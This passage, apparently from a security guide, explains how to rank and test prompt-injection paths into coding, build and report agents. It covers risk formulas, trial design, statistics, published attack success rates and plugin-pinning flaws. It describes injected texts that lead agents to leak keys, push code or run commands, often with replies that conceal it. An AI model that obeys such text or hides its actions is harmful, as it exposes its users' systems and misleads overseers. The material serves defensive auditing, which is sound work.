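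The first path should rank higher only if the comment box attracts more than about 1.7 times as many hostile texts as the customer form. This comparison is much easier to judge than the number of attacks per year. A team with a popular public repository and a little-known form might well conclude that the comment box exceeds that ratio. If the team can't tell, the two paths are tied, and it should start with the one that takes less work to fix.

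Two paths from the same entry point usually have similar values of A, so the team can compare them without this step. Attackers favour some actions over others, but the difference was modest in the GitHub attacks. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and eight to forge its verdict.

If there are more than a handful of paths, the team can give every uncertain term a low and a high value, then use a spreadsheet to draw random values from those ranges a thousand times and rank the paths each time. A path that ranks in the top three in 900 of the draws belongs near the top, even though nobody knows its exact yearly loss. If two paths keep changing places, the team should treat them as tied or measure the term that makes them swap. The ranges for A should be very wide, given the gap between an average project and Gemini CLI.

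The team should also make a second list that ignores A, L and F and sorts the paths by harm, then by how much the barriers let through. This assumes that somebody will attempt an attack and that the model will follow the text. The list puts too much weight on paths that few outsiders could use, but it doesn't change when attackers adopt a new technique or the team switches models, and a small team can draw it up in an afternoon. The team should start with the paths near the top of both lists.

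A path that ranks high only on the second list is usually a rare disaster, such as an injected command that deletes the production database and its backups. The formula gives a 1% chance of losing $5 million the same weight as a certain loss of $50,000. A large company might accept that weighting, but a small one could survive losing $50,000 and not $5 million. If a single successful attack could ruin the business, the team should put a hard barrier on that path whatever its yearly loss, for example by keeping the backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them.

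## Testing whether the ranking is right

The example team based its two lists partly on guesses. Nobody has checked how often the coding agent follows text in an issue comment, or whether a customer's remark reaches the report agent's prompt intact. The team can replace those guesses by running trials with harmless text and counting how often the text loads (L), the model follows it (F) and the barriers let the action through (G).

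### Setting up a trial

The team first copies the workflow, keeping the same model, harness version, instructions, tools and settings. The copy also needs the real barriers, because the trial measures them. The team fills it with invented data and credentials that give no access to anything outside the copy. A made-up key is enough to test whether the agent would send a key away. Testing a push requires a working token for a throwaway repository, with the same rights there as the real token has on the real repository. With a made-up token, the server would refuse every push, and the barriers would look more effective than they are.

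The team then pairs each privileged action with a harmless marker action that uses the same tool. Creating a file with an agreed name can stand in for running a command, and sending a message to a test mailbox can stand in for emailing customer records. Some markers should look harmful, because a model or a developer may approve creating an empty file but refuse to send out a key. Inside the copy, for example, the agent can safely send a fake key to a server the team controls.

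The test server should have an ordinary name, because a suspicious one would make a tool look safer than it is. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven tools and found that Cursor and Cline would download and run a remote script but rejected addresses with obviously suspicious names.

The team then puts a test text at each entry point. Each text asks for the marker action and contains a made-up word that appears nowhere else. It should arrive by the route an outsider would use, so a customer's remark goes through the form and the monthly import, either of which could shorten or change it. The team should keep the test texts out of the public repository, where strangers' agents could read them. After each run, the team restores the copy, because text left in a memory file could influence the next run.

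Some runs should use the same text without the injected request. An agent may push a commit or contact a server as part of its ordinary work, and without these control runs the team would count that as a successful injection. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that leaks data after reading a link preview in *Silent Egress*. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted their test server, so they could attribute the contacts in other runs to the injected text.

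### What to record on each run

For each run, the team records whether the text loaded, whether the model attempted the marker action, which barrier, if any, stopped it, and whether the action took effect. If the made-up word appears in the logged context, the text loaded. The harness's log of tool calls shows attempts, provided it includes calls that a barrier later refused. A file, mailbox or server log shows whether the action took effect.

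Suppose three paths each get 100 runs:

| | Path P | Path Q | Path R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text loaded | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Model attempted the action | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| A barrier stopped it | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Action took effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These paths would rank equally if only the last row were recorded. On path P, the text seldom loads, so the trial has hardly tested the model. On path Q, the model never followed the text. On path R, it followed the text in 40% of runs, so a single rule that skips the approval prompt could make this path the most dangerous of the three.

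Successes are ambiguous in the same way. If the action takes effect in 2% of runs where the text loads, the model may follow the text 2% of the time with no working barrier, or 40% of the time with a barrier that stops 95% of attempts. A team that had predicted 10% couldn't tell from this result whether to correct F or G.

Lan and colleagues compared defences over 30 runs each, recording attempted, blocked and sent requests separately. A list of permitted sites, a filter for words associated with credentials and a filter for random-looking strings all kept the false key from leaving. The agent tried to send the key in every run with the list of permitted sites, which blocked every attempt. It tried in only 23% of runs with the word filter and in none with the filter for random-looking strings, so that last filter had nothing to block.

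Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring. But a filter outside the model shouldn't change what the model attempts unless the model learns about it, so a difference in the set-up or counting seems at least as likely an explanation. Only the list of permitted sites clearly caused its result.

The agent's reply to the user is a poor substitute for these records, because it looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks in that study. An attempt can also be missing from the list of commands. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that an agent without terminal access can still write a harmful call into source code that a developer later runs. The team should therefore also search changed files for the marker action.

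### How many runs are enough

If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a success | Upper 95% bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

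Sixty runs without a success are still consistent with a success rate near 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the team needs about 600 runs without a success.

The n for each term is the number of runs that reached that stage. Path P had 100 runs but only four loads, so its following rate could be as high as 53%, compared with 3% for path Q. On path R, the barrier stopped all 40 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

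Comparing two paths takes more runs than most people expect. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the usual approximation for the number of runs on each path is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 5% and 10%, this comes to about 430 runs on each path. For 2% and 20%, about 50 are enough. A ranking seldom depends on a twofold difference, since the guesses about attackers and losses are much rougher than that. The team can enter the upper bounds in its spreadsheet as the high values for F and G and see whether the order changes. If it doesn't, more runs on those paths would be a waste of money.

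The team can also run a different number of trials for each stage. Sending a remark through the form, the import and the monthly report is slow, so the team might do that 20 times to measure L. It can then save the context at the point where the text has loaded and restart the agent from there several hundred times to measure F. Testing a credential limit takes only a few direct calls, because a token without push rights fails the same way every time.

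These calculations assume independent runs, and repeated runs of one text aren't independent evidence about other texts. If the team runs m trials of each text, the effective number of runs is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the results for one text are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different texts) to 1 (always the same). Take 600 runs made up of 20 texts with 30 runs each. With ρ at 0.3, they are worth only about 62 independent runs, which brings the bound back to nearly 5%. Writing more texts would help much more than repeating the same 20.

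### Fixed texts and attackers who try again

An attacker who can reword a failed comment and try again will do better than a fixed set of test texts suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

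If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. A team that tried each scenario once would still have reported a success rate under 5% for a model that a persistent attacker could compromise in most scenarios.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether an injection succeeds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, built AIShellJack, which plants injections in instruction files, also called rule files. For 20 of the injections, they kept the requested action the same and varied the text around it. One version succeeded 19 times out of 20, and another never did. Changing the developer's request made much less difference, with 15 to 19 successes. A team that tested only the weakest version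 would have concluded that its agent was safe.

After testing the fixed texts, someone who knows the workflow should therefore make a set number of attempts on each important path, perhaps 200, and revise the text after every failure. They should also record how many attempts came before the first success. They should then measure F in fresh runs of the best text, because a text chosen for doing well in a few runs will usually do worse in the next batch.

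### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

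Coding had the lowest rate of the three kinds of task, at 2.5%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 4.8% for other tool use. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, resembled the models' safety training. If so, a team with unusual tools shouldn't expect the same resistance.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from weak models can therefore all fail on a strong model without showing how it would do against better attacks.

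This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the public part of the collection. To limit misuse, the researchers released only 95 attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen but failed to transfer to any closed model. A team that runs them against the closed models from the competition should therefore expect almost no successes. The researchers offer to run the full benchmark on request, which would be much more informative.

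Successful attacks also failed fairly often when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, repeated attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time. So one success proves that an attack through that path can work, but the team has to run the same text several times to estimate how often it does.

### Why published rates don't fit another team's agent

Published success rates for injection attacks on coding agents range from well under 1% to 84%, depending on the harness, the model, what the attacker knows and what the researchers count as a success. A team that took F from one of these studies instead of running its own trials could be off by a factor of a hundred.

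AIShellJack gives the clearest evidence about the harness. It has 314 injections covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. Liu and colleagues used it on Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models available in May 2025. These are the success rates on one TypeScript project:

| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
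| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor, but Claude was in Copilot, so even the order of the models differed between the two harnesses. With Cursor's automatic model selection, the rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects.

Maloyan and Namiot's survey links the 41% and 84% figures to different attacker goals, but in the original results the figures come from different tools and models. Cursor's average rates were 62.7% for persistent access and 55.6% for data theft.

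Liu and colleagues turned off all approvals and ran each test once. Their program counted an attack as a success even if the agent carried out only part of the requested action, but a manual check found that 89.6% of successes were complete. The figures are therefore probably close to the rate at which those models follow injected instructions. They don't measure how many attempts a team's own barriers would stop, and the models are now well over a year old.

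In a November 2025 comparison of seven tools, Huang and colleagues connected each tool to a server whose tool descriptions contained one of four injections, then classed the outcome as safe, partial or unsafe. Cursor was unsafe in all four tests, while Claude Desktop was safe in three and partial in one. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read secret files, but Claude Code, running the same model, was rated only partial. The difference may be due to the harness or to chance.

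A class such as "partial" can't go into the formula, and some of the classes describe the tool's design more than the model's behaviour. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the deceptive-link test because a terminal doesn't display such links. In the remote-script test, Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to, so their "unsafe" result partly measures obedience to the user. The comparison is more useful for finding weak points to test in a particular tool, such as call details that the approval prompt hides.

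At the other extreme, the agent in the link-preview study leaked the false key in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model, far smaller than those behind the leading coding agents. Lan and colleagues also put the key directly in the context, gave the model minimal instructions and inserted the page's text unfiltered. They argue that larger models might do worse because such models follow instructions more reliably. In the competition, however, the more capable Claude models resisted better. Across all the models in the competition, the link between capability and resistance was weak enough to be due to chance, so a team can't adjust the 88% up or down for its own model.

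Attackers differ just as much in what they know. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Someone who comments on a public issue usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

They also counted an attack only if it met further conditions, usually that the agent's reply concealed what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those met the further conditions, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter met them, so its following rate was probably nearer 2% than the published 0.5%. In a team's ranking, a pushed backdoor counts as harm whether or not the agent mentions it, so F should be the share of all attempts in which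 the agent carried out the harmful action.

### Rates by surface in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes on its tests of a new model. In an article on the card for Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat noted that other developers' cards didn't separate prompt injection rates by surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 does this for four of its models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on and without additional safeguards:

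| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 was about as vulnerable as Opus 5 in coding but eight times as vulnerable in a browser. Sonnet 5 was less vulnerable than Opus 5 on two surfaces and more vulnerable on the third. If the coding agent also browses the web, the team needs separate trials for browsing, whatever the coding result on the card.

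The columns aren't directly comparable because each surface had a different attacker. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practised the same scenarios on earlier models. For computer use, Shade trained directly on the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario.

Comparing cards over time is also risky. VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 coding attempts against Opus 4.6, yet the later Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 7%. Either the newer model was weaker or the test had become harder, and the rates alone don't show which. The rate then fell by more than a factor of ten with Opus 5, so a single model update may make a team's own figures out of date.

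The card also counts the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 scenarios, about a third, had at least one success. The rate per attempt is the better match for the ranking if the team has defined A to count single hostile texts, and the rate per scenario is better if A counts attackers who will keep trying.

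The results are better with safeguards on. Probes that inspect tool results cut Opus 5's attack success rate in the coding test to 0.18%, with successes in four scenarios. In the browser test, auto mode stopped every attack across 129 scenarios. By the formula for zero successes, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios, and the team's own scenarios may differ from those tested. The card's figures are most useful before the trials, for choosing between models and setting a first range for F.

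### Test tools and what they record

Several research groups have released their test programs, and a team can adapt them instead of starting from nothing. They differ in which stages they record:

| Tool | How the text gets in | Attempts | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition kit by Dziemian and colleagues | A prepared conversation already contains it | Compares tool calls with the target action, and also scores the reply | No separate record |
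| AIShellJack by Liu and colleagues | In a rule file that the task usually names | Logs commands and saves the changed code | Turned off |
| Link-preview test by Lan and colleagues | The program inserts the page's text | Logs attempted requests | Logs blocked and sent requests separately |
| Test server by Huang and colleagues | In the description of a connected tool | A person notes the call and its details | A person notes warnings and confirmations |
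| TrustProbe by Wang and colleagues | In a skill that the agent loads | Looks for a marker in the call's arguments | Permissive settings |

All five ensure that the text reaches the agent, so none can measure L for the example team. The link-preview test comes closest to producing the record a team needs for the later stages, but the team would have to replace the test's small agent with its real one. The competition kit is better for comparing models on texts the team has written. Most of the older benchmarks are less suitable, because none of the eight in Dziemian and colleagues' comparison covers coding agents.

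For an agent such as Codex or Claude Code, a short script around the real harness may be less work than any of these. The script needs to restore the copy, start the task, save the context and tool calls, and look for the marker. The results fit in a spreadsheet with one row per run. Each row should also record the model, harness version, settings and exact test text, because otherwise nobody can tell after an update whether a changed rate comes from the model or the test.

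## A worked audit with its checklist

Suppose a firm with 30 developers sells booking software and maintains a popular open-source library. The firm, its inputs and its trial results are invented, so the figures illustrate the method and aren't evidence of what a real firm would lose.

### Five paths and their first ranking

The firm has four agents. A build agent runs on the build server, where it sorts new public issues, and has a token that can write to the repository. A coding agent with a shell runs on the developers' laptops, where it reads the error tracker and fetches web pages. A report agent receives customers' remarks through a binding and can send mail. A read-only assistant answers questions about files in a shared folder, including the CSV file that a colleague uses to import the customers' remarks.

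The firm uses the ranking formula to calculate the yearly loss for each path. It multiplies the number of hostile texts a year (A), the share that load (L), the following rate (F), the share of attempts that get past the barriers (G) and the loss per success (I). Both losses are in thousands of dollars.

| Path (all inputs invented) | A | L | F | G | I | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
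| Public issue to build agent with write token | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 200 | 24 |
| Customer CSV, stored, then bound into the report agent's prompt | 2 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1 | 150 | 8.1 |
| Error-tracker event to coding agent with shell | 3 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 200 | 7.2 |
| Web page to coding agent with approval | 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 200 | 1.8 |
| The same CSV, read directly by the read-only assistant | 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.075 |

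The issue path ranks first because the build agent reads every new issue and nobody approves its actions. However, four hostile texts a year is a high guess, since Nakibly and Babo counted about that many for Google's Gemini CLI, which is much better known than most projects. With one a year, the issue path would cost $6,000 and drop to third.

One CSV file appears twice in the ranking, second for its path through the report agent and last for its path through the assistant. A and F are the same for both paths, but the yearly loss through the report agent is 108 times as large. On that path, the binding loads 1.8 times as many of the remarks, 20 times as many attempts get past the barriers, and each success causes three times the loss. If the firm had given the file a single score, it would have overrated the assistant's risk or underrated the report agent's. Deleting the file from the shared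 folder would close only the path through the assistant, because the remarks are already in the database.

The cost of the web path depends heavily on how careful the developers are. The firm makes the coding agent ask for approval before it runs a command in any session that has fetched a web page, and a G of 0.3 means that developers refuse 70% of the harmful commands. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused under 14%. With a G of 0.86, the web path would cost about $5,200 a year instead of $1,800. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) quotes researcher Alon Hertz, who says that agents take vendors' documentation as ground truth and that their supervisors don't question it either. That is one researcher's opinion, but it fits the testers' results.

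The firm also makes the second list, which ignores A, L and F and sorts by harm and then by G. The issue path is again first, followed by the tracker, web and report paths. The read-only assistant is last on both lists. Even if it followed every hostile text it loaded, it would cost the firm only $2,500 a year.

### What 60 runs on each path settle

The firm had no data on following rates, so it put 3% in every row. F therefore had no effect on the first ranking, but it could change the order a great deal if the true rates differ between rows.

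The firm tests the issue path and the tracker path first because they are near the top of both lists. For each path, someone writes 60 harmless texts and runs each one once, starting with the text already loaded in the context.

| | Issue path | Tracker path |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss on the first guess | 24 | 7.2 |
| Runs in which the model followed the text | 1 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Measured F, with 95% interval | 1.7% (0.3% to 8.9%) | 20% (12% to 32%) |
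| New yearly loss, with 95% interval | 13.3 (2.4 to 71) | 48 (28 to 76) |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" when successes are few. For a measured share p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The firm then multiplies each end by the product of the other four terms, which is 800 for the issue path and 240 for the tracker path.

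The tracker path now ranks first, but the two intervals overlap. Two estimates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive here. If every following rate was equally likely before the trials and the other four terms are right, there is about an 88% chance that the tracker path is riskier. About 130 runs on each path would probably settle the order if the measured rates are close to the true ones, though 200 would be safer because successes on the issue path are rare.

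The 60 runs show that 3% was too low for the tracker path, where even the bottom of the interval is about four times that guess. The guess could still be right for the issue path, where 3% is well inside the interval.

The report path may be the most urgent one to test next. Its $8,100 figure still relies on the guess that has just proved badly wrong elsewhere, and at the tracker path's rate of 20% the figure would be $54,000. A firm that took the new ranking at face value would put the report path third and might do nothing about it.

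These intervals cover only chance variation in F. They don't include the uncertainty about A, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, or the possibility that an attacker who rewords failed texts would do better than the firm's 60.

Published figures would have been a poor substitute for the trials. Muncaster reports that agents ran the command 85% of the time in Tenet's attack through Sentry, the real counterpart of the tracker path. That rate combines F with the effect of whatever barriers were in place. If the firm had used 0.85 as F and multiplied it by its own G, it would have got $204,000 a year, more than four times the result from its own runs.

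Any filtering by the tracker itself, such as the content filter that SC Media says Sentry added, belongs in L. To measure the filter's effect, the firm has to send some test errors through the tracker, because runs that start with the text already loaded skip the filter.

### Fixing a path and ranking again

Six of the 30 developers run the coding agent in a sandbox that blocks the harmful commands, which is how the firm arrived at a G of 0.8 for the tracker path. It now turns the sandbox on for everyone, limits outgoing connections to a short list of sites, and removes cloud keys from the sessions. If this lowers G to 0.05, the yearly loss falls to:

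3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $3,000

The change saves about $45,000 a year. The first guess of 3% would have put the saving at only $6,750, and the firm might have decided that maintaining 24 more sandboxes wasn't worth it. Even at the bottom of the tracker path's interval, the saving is more than $26,000, so the trials were good enough to justify the sandboxes, although they didn't show which of the two paths was worse.

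However, 0.05 is only a target until somebody tests it. If the firm replays the 12 commands that the model attempted and the new sandbox stops them all, G could still be as high as 22%. That would leave the tracker path at about $13,000, level with the issue path. To support 5%, the sandbox has to stop about 60 varied attempts. The firm can write these commands without the model and have a program run them inside the sandbox.

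The issue path is now first again, at $13,300. The build agent only has to choose labels, so the firm can take away its write token and have a plain script set the label. That takes perhaps an afternoon, and the firm should have done it before running any trials. Trials are most useful when a fix takes a lot of work or makes the agent less useful, and removing a right the agent doesn't need does neither.

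### The checklist

The table lists the audit steps in the order a firm does them. Earlier steps don't depend on later ones, so a firm that runs out of time can still use the results of the steps it has finished.

| Step | What to do | Evidence that counts as done | Sign that it was done badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | For each agent, on each kind of machine, list its tools, instruction and settings files, plugins, connected servers and credentials | A logged context from every kind of job, with each passage matched to a row | Text in a log that matches no row |
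| List | Name the least privileged person who can write to each entry point | A harmless post from an outside account that turns up in a logged context | "Staff" or "internal" next to a store that imports outside text |
| List | For each store, note who writes, who reads and with what rights, how long text stays, and whether the firm can trace and purge it | A few records traced back to the people who wrote them | One row for a store that several agents read with different rights |
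| Trace | List the privileged actions open to each agent | The rights attached to each credential, taken from the service that issued it | Actions copied from tool descriptions |
| Trace | Follow each entry point through files, tickets, databases and memory until no new agent turns up | A reason in every struck cell that names the missing tool or right | "The model would refuse" as a reason, or no paths through storage at all |
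| Judge barriers | Try to get past each technical limit | A refused call made with the agent's own credential, and a blocked connection from a program the agent started | A screenshot of a setting |
| Judge barriers | Read the approval rules on every developer's machine | A list of what skips the prompt, and a trial in which nothing changes until someone approves | Credit for a prompt that most developers have turned off |
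| Rank | Give each path its own A, L, F, G and I | A low and a high value for each term, marked as measured or guessed | The same score for every path from one file |
| Rank | Make a second list by harm and barriers alone | Both lists, and a hard barrier on any path that could ruin the firm | A rare disaster at the bottom of the only list |
| Test | Send harmless texts by the route an outsider would use | For each run, whether the text loaded, the model attempted the action, a barrier stopped it and the action took effect | "No successful attacks", without the number of runs that reached the model |
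| Test | Work out what the results could change | Intervals for the yearly loss, and the decisions that hold at both ends | A new order based on one or two successes |
| Test | Test again after each fix | Varied attempts against the new barrier | A lower G entered on the day somebody changed the setting |
| Record | Save the model, harness version, settings, test texts and results | Identifiers of the installed code and a list of installed packages | Version numbers copied from a settings file |
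| Record | Name an owner for each open path and for the repeat of the audit | Dated decisions, including the risks the firm has accepted and why | A repeat date in the calendar and no list of events that would bring it forward |

Most items in the evidence column would look different if the step had failed. A blocked connection is evidence that the sandbox works, but a screenshot of the sandbox setting would look the same even if the sandbox were broken.

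Approval prompts need this kind of check. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, the security company Wiz found that one assistant wrote its changes to disk before the Accept and Reject buttons appeared. An auditor who checked only that the buttons existed would have wrongly counted them as a barrier.

For a firm of 30, listing and tracing will probably take the most time. A smaller team can shorten the ranking to the second list and test only the top two or three paths. It should still keep the record, which takes little work during the audit and is almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

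### Why a recorded version may not be the code that runs

A plugin marketplace can review a plugin's code and then pin the plugin to the reviewed snapshot. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character identifier that the version-tracking program Git gives each snapshot. An auditor would naturally record the hash and assume the plugin's code can't change.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which Nevo, Granat and Hoffman published on 17 September 2026, explains why pinning a plugin to a reviewed snapshot wasn't safe in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that the code they received matched it. Git lets a branch, a named line of development, have a name that looks like a commit hash. In three of the agents, whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use such a branch to replace the reviewed snapshot with other code. Gemini CLI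 had a different mistake with the same result. The substituted code could do anything on the machine that the employee running the agent could do.

Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article for The Next Web, describes an agent that reports a clean install at the pinned commit even though it has installed the attacker's code. An auditor's record would then be wrong even though it matched the settings file.

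Background updates made the problem worse. Help Net Security quotes AIR as explaining that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default and repeat the same unchecked step with each update. When a marketplace moves a pin to a newer version, the swap can reach a plugin that the firm installed and inspected months earlier.

AIR sells its own marketplace and reports that customers who use it were not affected, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. The "millions of agents affected" in its title presumably counts everyone who runs one of the four products, rather than machines where somebody swapped a plugin. An attacker would also have needed control of the plugin's repository. The branch trick doesn't work on GitHub, which rejects such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them.

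But the flaw itself isn't in much doubt. AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents. In response, Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. When Constantin wrote on 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

Constantin describes the repair as one added line that looks up the commit on disk and stops unless it matches the pin. An auditor can make the same comparison by hand for every installed plugin. Saving a hash of the plugin's files also helps, because a program can change them after the install without changing the commit. The comparison has to run after each update, so the firm should have a scheduled script do it.

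Code can also change without an attacker. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found in the company's lab. The server's unchanged settings specified one exact release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption. The launcher fixed the server's own version but fetched its dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment.

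Lagermann's example is a single server, but the cause seems to be common. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers, and the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, install or build. The record should therefore list every installed package for each connected server.

Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a list of exact packages with their hashes and starting it directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages matched the original list every time. But frozen code gets old. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, and some of those affected security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected one the next morning. A firm with nobody to do that may be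 safer with a weekly update that it records.

The installed code is sometimes older than the recorded version. A reply in *Plugin marketplace sync is stale*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, confirms a known bug in which the "Update/Reinstall" button reinstalls the old local copy of a plugin. A developer could press it after a security fix, record the plugin as up to date, and still be running the vulnerable version. Comparing the installed files with the intended release would catch this too.

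### When to repeat the audit

The firm's ranking describes one set of agents, tools and permissions. Most changes to that set affect only part of the ranking, so the firm can usually redo a few rows instead of the whole audit.

| Event | What it can change | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Privileged actions, and the text that reaches the agent | The tool's entries in the matrix, then the new paths |
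| New permission | G, I and the reasons for struck cells | Every path that ends at that agent |
| New model | F | Trials on the highest paths, with new texts as well as the old ones |
| Changed plugin | Instructions, settings and the code that runs | Comparison of the files, then trials if instructions or tools changed |
| New data connection | Entry points and L | The search through storage, starting from the new source |
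| Incident | A, I and anything the attacker altered | Settings and stores on every affected machine, then the full ranking |

A new tool should be audited before the next annual review. Cline added an issue-sorting agent, and Khan dates the resulting vulnerability from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Because it lasted 50 days, even a quarterly audit could easily have missed it entirely.

A new permission can seem trivial when someone requests it but greatly increase the risk. Suppose the fictional firm gives its read-only assistant a mail tool so that it can send people their answers. If nothing stops the mail, G rises from 0.05 to 1. A leak could now cost as much as one from the report agent, so I rises from 50 to 150. The path that ranked last goes from $75 to $4,500 a year, although the file, the customers and the model have not changed.

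Changing the model can have as large an effect, in either direction. In Nakibly and Babo's replays, one small, fast model carried out 19% of real attacks from GitHub. If the firm had kept the write token on its build agent and moved the job to a model like that to save money, the issue path would have risen from $13,300 to $152,000. Vendors sometimes change the model behind a name or a default setting, so the firm should check its logs to see which model answered.

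Plugins are harder because they can change without anyone noticing. In *Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*, Msusu asked on Cursor's forum whether a plugin's author could add new instructions or tools without the user's consent. Someone replying on Cursor's behalf explained that the editor automatically picks up a reviewed marketplace update at its next refresh, which can happen when the developer clicks on the window. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is on the plugin's default branch at that moment, with no pin or check of the contents. AIR describes pinned plugins in Claude Code, so the protection presumably depends on where the plugin comes from. In either case, the trigger should be a difference in the installed files, found by the scheduled script, because developers can't report an update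 they didn't see.

Security alerts aren't enough either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let a malicious MCP server run programs on a developer's Windows machine. The vendor fixed it on 28 September 2026 without an advisory or an entry in the public vulnerability database. It had told the researchers who found the flaw that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. A firm that relied on alerts would not have learned that it needed to update, or that the vendor left users to guard against malicious MCP servers themselves. The firm should therefore treat a new version of the agent like a changed plugin.

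People often add new data connections without realizing that they are changing an AI system. For example, a support manager may connect the customer mailbox to the task tracker, which the coding agent already reads. The simplest way to catch this is to add the question "Does an agent read the destination?" to the form people already use to request integrations. If the firm has no such form, checking the logs monthly for text that matches no row will find some of these connections, though late.

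Removing the malicious package after an incident may not be enough. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that worms in the Shai-Hulud family add commands to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code. These commands remain after someone uninstalls the package because the settings are stored elsewhere. He also summarises a Mandiant report from September 2026 in which an attacker took over a live coding-assistant session at a software company and spread a worm through about 100 internal repositories. His post is a second-hand account, but it gives companies good reason to compare the settings on every affected machine with the copies they saved during the audit.

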